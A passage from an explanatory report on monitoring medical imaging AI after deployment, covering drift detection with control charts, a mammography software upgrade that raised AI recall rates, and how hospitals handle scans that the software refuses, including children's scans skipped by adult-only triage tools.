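The study provides little evidence about scanners because Kore and colleagues kept only images from the ten most-used devices, which had produced about 98% of the total. This was a sensible way to clean the data, but it removed the images from rarely used devices that a scanner check could have flagged.

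### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to notice when a production process changes. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, most of them researchers at the FDA, applied two kinds of chart to medical images. The simpler one plots a daily average and raises an alarm when it falls more than three standard deviations from its normal value. The other, called CUSUM, adds up small deviations from one day to the next:

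Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

Here xᵢ is today's average, μ₀ is its normal value, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. An alarm sounds when S passes a limit, commonly four standard deviations. A second sum detects falls in the same way.

Suppose one of the hospital's CT scanners takes 25 chest scans a day. The standard error of the daily mean is then 0.2 standard deviations of a single scan, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations moves the mean by 1.5 standard errors. The simple chart has about a 7% chance of detecting this each day, so it takes 15 days on average to raise an alarm. The CUSUM total grows by about one unit a day (1.5 minus the allowance of 0.5) and passes its limit of four after about five days. About 125 scans go through before the CUSUM alarm, compared with about 375 for the simple chart.

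CUSUM is faster than the simple chart but gives more false alarms. With these settings and normally distributed daily averages, it gives one about every 168 days, compared with every 370 for the simple chart. A hospital running five CUSUM charts on each of six scanners would get a false alarm about every six days, and staff might soon stop investigating them.

Zamzmi and colleagues simulated a clinic that processes 100 images a day for 60 days. In the CT test, up to 1% of the slices had the wrong orientation in the first month and 3% to 5% in the second. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the increase. The simple chart raised one on day 34, but most of the later days fell within its limits. In the X-ray test, where the extra images were of other body parts or from other types of scan, CUSUM raised an alarm on the first day of the change.

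The single-image check in the CT test caught 98.5% of wrongly oriented slices but also flagged 11.6% of the good ones. Staff would see about 12 flags on an ordinary day and about 15 on a day when 4% of slices were wrongly oriented. That difference is well within daily variation, so only a chart of results accumulated over time would show that something had changed.

A third test introduced children's X-rays. CUSUM detected them quickly, but it had also raised false alarms before any arrived. Zamzmi and colleagues warn against taking the detection as evidence of a change in age group, because the children's X-rays also came from a different site and probably from different machines. All these changes were sudden and artificial. The paper was written largely by FDA staff, but it is research, not FDA policy.

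### A software upgrade in breast screening

The clearest evidence of how a scanner change can affect an AI system comes from breast screening in the Grampian region of Scotland. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran Mia, a commercial AI program, on stored mammograms from 55,916 screening visits between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each visit a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. The study was retrospective, so its results did not affect any woman's care.

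At the maker's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it usually scored women with cancer higher than women without, and the problem was mostly the threshold. The maker used 16,204 of the visits to set a new threshold of 0.2938 for the site.

With the new threshold, Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the five mammography machines, on a different date for each. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed. Its monthly recall rate rose roughly threefold, from between 8.3% and 13.2% on the old version to between 23.8% and 38.6% on the new one.

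The maker then set a separate threshold for each version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. After this second adjustment, Mia's recall rate was 13.0% on the 45,444 visits not used for calibration, and it would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers the screening had found. The first human reader had recalled 5.4% of the women, including 261 of the 303.

A rule that checked the scanner's manufacturer would have caught nothing, because Hologic made all five machines and Mia's developers had trained and tested it on Hologic mammograms. A rule that checked the scanner's model would have stopped every image from the first day and prevented the first problem, because the developers had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model and had never evaluated it on this one. But once the site had its own threshold, someone would have added the model to the permitted list, and the rule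 would have missed the upgrade.

A rule that checked the software version would have detected the upgrade on the first image, since the information was in the headers, where the researchers found the cause. But someone must decide to list versions before knowing that they matter. If the rule only attached a warning, as the nodule detector's rule might, it would have helped only if someone investigated the warning.

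Comparing the pixels might well have detected the upgrade, because it included several changes that could affect how the images looked. The result would have depended on which features were compared, and nobody tested this. The human readers did no worse after the upgrade, so the difference in the images can't have impaired their performance.

A monitor on Mia's output would have detected the change after a delay. If Mia normally recalls 11 women in 100, chance will usually keep the count between 5 and 17, so 30 recalls in 100 would stand out. The machines averaged about 310 visits a month each, so 100 visits would take about ten days. But the monitor would have to track each machine separately. If only one of five machines were upgraded and their results were pooled, the expected count in 100 visits would rise only from 11 to about 15, which looks like ordinary variation.

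Detecting the change was also easier than correcting it. Setting a threshold properly requires mammograms from women known to have cancer, and the service found only 450 cancers in three years. Only 66 came after the upgrade, so the maker asked for 35 more cases to make the new threshold more reliable. The maker's first calibration had used 200 cancers, which this service would take about 16 months to find. A hospital could instead choose the threshold that restores the old recall rate, which requires only a few hundred mammograms, but this assumes that the upgrade raised the scores without changing their order.

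The same shortage of cancer cases affects thresholds for different makes of machine. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a Swiss study, compared a single threshold for all its devices with a separate threshold for each, but it had only 130 cancers across three devices.

Like Mia, Google's mammography system needed adjustment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated the system first on 115,973 stored mammograms from five NHS screening services, then in a live trial at 12 sites, where it processed 9,266 cases without influencing care. On the stored mammograms, it was more sensitive than the first human reader (54.1% against 43.7%, counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later). In the live trial, the researchers found a shift in the data and had to recalibrate the threshold, even though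 the stored mammograms came from the same health service.

### A fall in performance without a clear cause

In Scotland, the researchers could trace the rise in recalls to a single upgrade. At Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam the cause is much harder to identify. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, connected their system to the hospital's image archive for the last two months of 2020 and compared its answers with 6,285 radiology reports. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive answers that are right:

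F1 = TP / (TP + (FP + FN)/2)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The F1 score was 0.831 on the developers' own validation images and 0.653 at the hospital.

The system already had runtime checks. Software checked the header for the type of X-ray and the body part, and a separate network then rejected anything that was not a chest X-ray taken from back to front. These checks excluded knee X-rays and side views, but they were not designed to detect a different population or an unfamiliar machine.

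Some of the fall in F1 probably came from a lower share of abnormal X-rays rather than from the system reading images less well. F1 depends on how common abnormal X-rays are, and they made up 48.4% of the training set but 27.9% of the hospital's cases. At the hospital, the system had a sensitivity of 68.6% and a specificity of 83.9%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its F1 score would have been about 0.74 if 48.4% of the cases had been abnormal. If the validation images had about the same share of abnormal cases as the training images, the change in that share accounts for roughly half of the fall.

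Nguyen and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the rest. The training images came from two types of digital X-ray equipment, and the hospital used only one of them. Many of the abnormal cases the system missed involved broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training images. The hospital's radiologists also had information about their patients that the software lacked.

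The reference answers may have been wrong as well. The researchers' software counted a report as normal only if it contained a standard phrase for each of four regions of the chest. If a radiologist described a healthy chest in other words, the software counted the report as abnormal, and a system that correctly called the image normal was marked as having missed something. The study has no breakdown by machine and no second reading of the images, so it can't show how much each of these factors contributed, and it isn't good evidence that a change of scanner lowered the system's F1 by 0.18.

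### Scanner, patients and disease

Scanners, patients and diseases often change together in hospital records, which makes it hard to tell which change affected an AI system's outputs. Suppose a hospital that uses an AI nodule detector opens a lung screening clinic and buys a scanner for it. The detector's outputs on that scanner will differ from those on the older ones because the machine is new, the patients are healthier and fewer of them have cancer. Collecting more scans doesn't separate these effects, because every patient scanned on the new machine comes from the new clinic.

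An alarm by itself also doesn't identify what changed. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023) describes software that checks on X-rays whether a feeding tube is in the right place. Its drift test responded to a sudden change of X-ray manufacturer and to a sudden change in patients' ages, with p < 0.001 in both cases, so someone who saw only the p-value could not tell which had happened. The method by Roschewitz and colleagues described earlier has the same limit.

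Header fields can narrow the possibilities. If the manufacturer field has changed and the patients' ages haven't, the scanner is the first thing to investigate. This is a reason to keep CheXstray's measures separate instead of merging them into one score, which would hide which of them changed. But header fields can only show what changed at about the same time.

In the Scottish study, the four machines happened to be upgraded on different dates, and the AI's recall rate jumped each time, so a coincidental change in the women screened is very unlikely to explain the jumps. The first human reader's monthly recall rate stayed in roughly the same range, 3.8–6.9% before the upgrade and 2.5–7.9% after it. If more women had been arriving with suspicious findings, that rate should have risen too.

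A hospital can get the same advantages deliberately by upgrading one scanner at a time, a few weeks apart, and plotting each scanner's data separately. For CT, where the scanner allows it, the hospital can also process the same raw measurements with both the old and new software, which makes the comparison a paired experiment instead of an observational one.

### Advice on scanner changes and a shared registry

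In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (March 2026), the Royal College of Radiologists advises British radiology departments to monitor AI performance across different scanners and image-processing software. It asks them to be particularly vigilant after an update to the AI, the scanner or the processing software, and suggests asking suppliers whether they revalidate performance when a new scanner arrives. It also advises departments to track how often the AI and the radiologist disagree. In an invented example, disagreement about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which prompts a review of the cases and closer monitoring.

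The Royal College of Radiologists' advice uses the Scottish mammograms as a case study but merges the two problems. It describes a recall rate that tripled to nearly 50% after the upgrade at a site already using the tool. In the original study, the figure near 50% came from the preset threshold over the whole period, and about four-fifths of those visits took place before the upgrades. The College's conclusion that tools should be validated again after every upgrade still holds.

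In a second case study, a department updated an AI program that measures lung nodules and ran the old and new versions on the same scans. The nodule counts differed in 80% of cases, and the sizes differed enough to change the follow-up in about 20% of patients. No check on incoming scans could have caught this, because the scans were identical. A chart of the program's outputs might have caught it, and a rule that each new version must be run on a set of stored scans before anyone uses it would have.

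The college also reminds departments of a legal duty, in force since October 2024, to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The inventory must include the AI's current version and the year the department installed it. The college's list of required entries omits the scanner's software version, which would have explained the Scottish recall rate. A department could add it, along with the date of each upgrade.

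A single hospital has few scanners and few upgrades to compare. In the United States, the American College of Radiology has launched Assess-AI, a registry for imaging AI, alongside the practice parameter described earlier. A registry that pools results from many sites could repeat the Scottish comparison on a larger scale. If 40 hospitals used the same nodule detector and upgraded the same scanner model in different months, a jump in results after each site's upgrade would suggest that the scanner was the cause. The pooled cases could also supply the confirmed cancers that a single hospital needs years to collect. Each result would have to include the scanner's model and software version.

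## What happens when a scan is refused

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest scans in a year, and 100 of them are unsuitable for its nodule detector. A runtime check catches 90% of the unsuitable scans and wrongly flags 5% of the suitable ones. It therefore flags 90 unsuitable scans and 495 of the 9,900 suitable ones, so about 15% of its alarms are correct. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the suitable scans instead, it would raise about 50 false alarms, and about 65% of its alarms would be correct.

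The hospital can't increase the share of correct alarms from 15% to 65% just by raising the threshold. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold high enough for a 0.5% false alarm rate would cut the share of unsuitable scans caught from 90% to about 64%. Catching 90% at that false alarm rate would require a check with an AUC above 0.99 instead of 0.98. The share of correct alarms also depends on how rare unsuitable scans are. If there were only 10 in the year, fewer than one alarm in fifty would be correct at a 5% false alarm rate.

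A hospital can also combine two checks. The last two rows of the table assume that each check catches 90% of unsuitable scans, has a 5% false alarm rate, and makes its errors independently of the other.

| Rule for refusing a scan | Unsuitable scans refused, of 100 | Suitable scans refused, of 9,900 | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 5% false alarm rate | 90 | 495 | 15% |
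| One check, 0.5% false alarm rate | 90 | 50 | 65% |
| Either of two checks flags it | 99 | 965 | 9% |
| Both checks flag it | 81 | 25 | 77% |

Real checks are rarely independent. For example, a grainy scan of a heavy patient may set off two checks that both measure noise. If the second check also flags half of the suitable scans that the first wrongly flags, refusing only scans that both checks flag leaves about 248 false alarms. About 25% of refusals are then correct, compared with 77% if the checks were independent.

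A header check and a comparison check are probably closer to independent, but acting only when a scan fails both would miss the problems that only one of them catches. It makes more sense to require agreement between two checks when they test for the same problem, and to act on either one when they test for different problems.

Whether refusing scans helps patients also depends on the share of refusals that are correct. In the first set of rates in the earlier example, the AI's output leads to one extra nodule found in every 200 suitable scans and one extra missed in every 50 unsuitable ones. At these rates, refusing 90 unsuitable scans prevents 1.8 missed nodules, but refusing 495 suitable ones causes about 2.5. Withholding the output does more good than harm only if more than 20% of refusals are correct.

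### Patients whom IDx-DR could not assess

The best early figures on refusal come from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. IDx-DR, the system tied to a single camera model, looks for this damage in photographs and gives a result without a doctor reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2017 test of IDx-DR at ten US primary care sites. IDx, the maker, funded the trial.

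Staff with no experience of eye photography received four hours of training. They took four photographs of each participant, and the software checked the quality within seconds. If it rejected the photographs, staff could retake them up to a set limit, then widen the pupils with eye drops and try again. The software accepted the first attempt for about 65% of participants, and 24% needed the drops.

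The software still refused 33 (4%) of the 852 people for whom the trial had an expert diagnosis. Ten of the 33 (30%) had disease serious enough to need a referral, compared with 24% of the people the system assessed. With so few refusals, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that refused patients were at least roughly as likely to need an eye doctor as those the system assessed.

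The number of cases that screening finds depends on what the clinic does for the 33 people whose scans were refused. Among the people it assessed, IDx-DR detected referable disease in 173 of the 198 who had it, or 87%. If the clinic treated a refusal as a negative result, screening would find 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. If the clinic referred all 33, screening would find 183 of 208, or 88%, but 23 people would have unnecessary appointments.

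The software may also refuse scans from some groups of patients more often than others. Of the 73 people left out of the main analysis, 48% had a clouded lens or one that the graders couldn't assess, compared with 10% of those included. Black participants made up 47% of those left out and 28% of those included. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple test of the two shares gives a p-value of about 0.001. These figures are only a rough guide to whom the software refused, because just 33 of the 73 were refusals and the other 40 had no completed expert grading.

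All 33 refusals were for image quality, and the camera was always the right one, so the 4% figure doesn't show how often a check on scanner and protocol would refuse a scan. Retaking the photographs can also fix a quality problem, but it doesn't help if the camera is unlisted.

### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

Google tested its retinopathy system at 11 clinics in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use it and interviewed them. Their paper, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), describes a tension between the image quality the system required and what clinics with few resources could produce.

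According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the eye images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing pictures, and were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye.

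The Thai figure counts images and the American one counts patients after repeated attempts, so they don't show that one system was five times as strict as the other. In the IDx-DR trial, too, about 35% of participants needed at least one retry. The trial's final rate was low partly because of staff time and eye drops, which a crowded clinic may not be able to spare.

Automatic referral would also have been very hard to sustain on a national scale. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and it aimed to screen 60% of those patients each year. If the software refused one patient in five, each specialist would have 2,700 extra appointments a year.

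During the study, Google changed the procedure so that eye specialists review the rejected images together with the patient's records, and patients travel only if the specialist thinks they need to (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The software's quality threshold could stay the same, because much of the burden had come from what happened after a rejection.

Both studies are now several years old, and IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, according to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. Newer figures come mostly from planned tests. A 2026 paper, *Assessment of Correlation Between Diabetic Retinopathy and Metabolic Biomarkers Using Artificial Intelligence*, cites validation results for the product EyeCheckup, which could assess 96.57% of cases with an Optomed camera and 100% with a Canon and a Topcon model. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening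 by deep learning*, a trial at nine primary care sites in Thailand, excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph, so its accuracy results don't cover them.

Refusal rates from routine use in 2025 and 2026 seem to be scarce. A hospital can ask for them, and the Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to make sure suppliers report failure rates and processing times. The hospital needs separate counts for poor quality, a failed header rule, an unusual comparison score and a software fault, rather than a single rate, because each has a different remedy.

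### Children whom the software skipped

When software that reorders a radiologist's list refuses a scan, it is quite possible that nobody finds out, whereas a patient at least learns of a refusal by an eye-screening system.

*AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* (Sammer, 2022) describes hospitals that treat both adults and children but run AI software only on adults' scans. In "at least a couple instances", staff saw no warning flag on a child's scan and assumed the software had found nothing abnormal, when it had not analysed the scan. Sammer, who chaired the American College of Radiology's group on AI for children, presents these as anecdotes and gives no details of injuries. The situation could be common, because by her count only six of the 193 FDA-cleared imaging tools listed in July 2022 were cleared for children, and none of those six was for triage, detection or diagnosis.

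In a memo the next month, the ACR Pediatric AI Workgroup warned that triage software is an immediate threat to children in hospitals where children and adults share a worklist. The memo gives the example of a brain haemorrhage, under the heading "Case scenario illustrating the problem". The Royal College of Radiologists later described the memo as a warning about a tool that failed to detect a haemorrhage in a child. The heading suggests that the case is an illustration, so the memo is weak evidence that this happened.

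It is safest to treat the Royal College's example as an illustration too, because the College introduces the case as hypothetical and then calls it an "anonymised clinical example". An emergency department uses AI to move abnormal CT head scans to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. A child with bleeding in the brain has a scan during a busy shift. The tool is not approved for children and leaves the scan where it is in the list. The radiographer who took the scan notices the abnormality but doesn't alert anyone, assuming the tool will. The radiologist reaches the scan several hours later.

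The tool was right to refuse the scan, and any header check on age would have done the same. But the child was still worse off than in a department with no AI. Adult scans that the tool flagged could move ahead of the child's, and if each report takes ten minutes, three flagged adults would add half an hour to the child's wait. Losing the radiographer's phone call probably did more harm, because the call could have brought the radiologist to the scan within minutes.

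The department in the example kept the tool for adults and changed the list so that every child's head scan goes to the top. This works while children are a small share of patients, since each one delays the adults only slightly. The Royal College also suggests that radiographers report critical findings directly to radiologists, or check that the tool has put the scan in the right place on the list.

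Testing the software on children could shrink the group it skips. *Performance of an Adult-Trained AI Algorithm for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* evaluated an adult haemorrhage detector on scans of patients aged 6 to 17 from 21 sites. But in an interview with Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Sammer asked what would happen to younger children, who would still not be triaged, if hospitals used such a tool from the age of six. Because they would be a smaller group, staff might more easily forget that the tool skips them.

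Incident databases are unlikely to show how often this happens. The FDA's public database, MAUDE, collects reports of device malfunctions, injuries and deaths, but software that skips a child's scan has worked as its maker intended. Staff may also blame the delay on a busy night. A small number of reports would therefore be poor evidence that such delays are rare. The British definition is broader. The Royal College tells departments to report any event that caused or nearly caused an injury, or affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment, whether or not the supplier is involved. This would include the delayed head scan.

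### Block, warn, lower the confidence or send to a person

AMLAS claim G6.9 requires an acceptable response when monitoring finds a problem, and which response is acceptable depends on the use. For the nodule detector, blocking is a good response to a failed header rule. If a correct header gives the patient's age as seven, the scan is almost certainly outside an adult product's operating context, so nearly all such refusals are right. Blocking is harder to justify for a comparison check with a 5% false alarm rate, because only 15% of its alarms are correct, which is below the break-even point calculated above.

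A warning keeps the output available, as in Coleman's proposal, where the doctor decides how far to trust it. Warnings work best when the radiologist can do something specific in response. For example, a radiologist who sees "Slices are 5 mm; tested up to 2.5 mm" can look harder for small nodules. "Unusual image" gives the radiologist nothing specific to check, and if about six in every seven such warnings are false, radiologists will probably learn to ignore them.

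Some outputs are too unreliable to show even with a warning. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* reports that one system trained on adults detected as few as 19% of tuberculosis cases when used to triage children's chest X-rays. A doctor who sees "negative, use with caution" from such a system may still be slightly reassured, and would be better off seeing no result.

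Lowering the network's confidence score for an unfamiliar scan is risky in software that ranks patients, because doubt about the scan can have the same effect as evidence that the patient is well. Suppose a head scan gets a bleeding score of 0.7, and the software prioritizes anything above 0.5. If it halves the score because the scanner is unfamiliar, the scan drops to 0.35 and loses its priority. The maker would also be guessing how much to lower the score unless it had measured accuracy on scans of that kind, and with those measurements it could set a proper threshold for them instead.

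The American College of Radiology's *Critical Test Result Acute Intracranial Hemorrhage* describes an algorithm that reports bleeding as present, absent or undetermined. A result of "present" or "undetermined" moves the scan up the reading list and alerts the technologist, who can contact the radiologist and keep the patient at the imaging centre until someone decides what to do. A hospital could treat a refused scan as undetermined. If a check refused 585 of 10,000 head scans and a tenth of all patients had bleeding, about 58 of the refused scans would be from patients with bleeding. This rule would move those scans up the list, along with more than 500 from patients without bleeding.

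Moving refused scans to the top of the list is no longer worthwhile if refusals suddenly rise. If new noise-reduction software caused the check to refuse nine in ten scans, moving them all up would leave the list in roughly its original order and produce a stream of alerts. The hospital therefore needs a second rule for mass refusals. It might suspend the AI for one scanner when more than half of that scanner's scans fail the check in a shift, tell everyone that triage is off, and return to the procedure it used before it had the AI.

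Sending refused scans to a person works only if that person has time to read them. In a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan anyway, the extra work is small. Where no person normally reads the scans, as with IDx-DR, someone has to pay for a reader in advance, or the refused patients will join a waiting list.

### Who must know, and what to record

The system should notify the radiographer of a refusal first, while the patient is still there. An eye photograph can be retaken at once. A second CT scan would mean more radiation, but many refusals don't require one. The 58-year-old man's scan in the earlier example was refused because the scanner had sent only 5 mm slices, and the radiographer could reconstruct thinner ones from the same raw measurements. Scanners usually keep those measurements for only a short time, so a message that arrives after a week may be too late.

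The radiologist needs to see a notice that the scan was refused and why, instead of an empty panel, and the notice should go into the archive with the images. Accepted scans also need a label saying they were analysed, so that a missing label is a sign that something went wrong. Wu and colleagues recommend that the result of the quality check accompany every measurement made from an eye image.

Staff also have to know in advance which patients the software excludes. The American College of Radiology's *Pediatric Radiology AI Resources* asks health systems that treat adults and children to consider the effect on children before they start using an algorithm only in adults. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to have the supplier confirm in writing which patient groups it has validated the product for. Where the software works without a doctor, the patient must be told plainly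 that a refusal does not mean the scan was normal, and given a date for the next step.

Besides the header values and rule version described earlier, the log should contain the comparison score, the threshold, the response, the person notified and the time they acknowledged the notification. The hospital should later add what a human reader found, because without it the hospital can't tell what share of its refusals were right.

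The log contains only scans that reached the software. A network fault or a wrong routing rule can stop a scan from reaching it, and the radiologist will see the same empty panel as for a refused scan. Comparing the log each day with the scanner's own list of examinations would reveal these cases.

Wrongly accepted scans are much harder to find than wrongly refused ones. In the example at the start, the check refuses 585 scans and accepts 9,415, of which 10 are unsuitable. A reviewer picking accepted scans at random would look through about 940 to find each unsuitable one. It takes less work to test the system every month with a few stored scans that it should refuse, including one from a child, and see whether the warning reaches the radiographer on duty.
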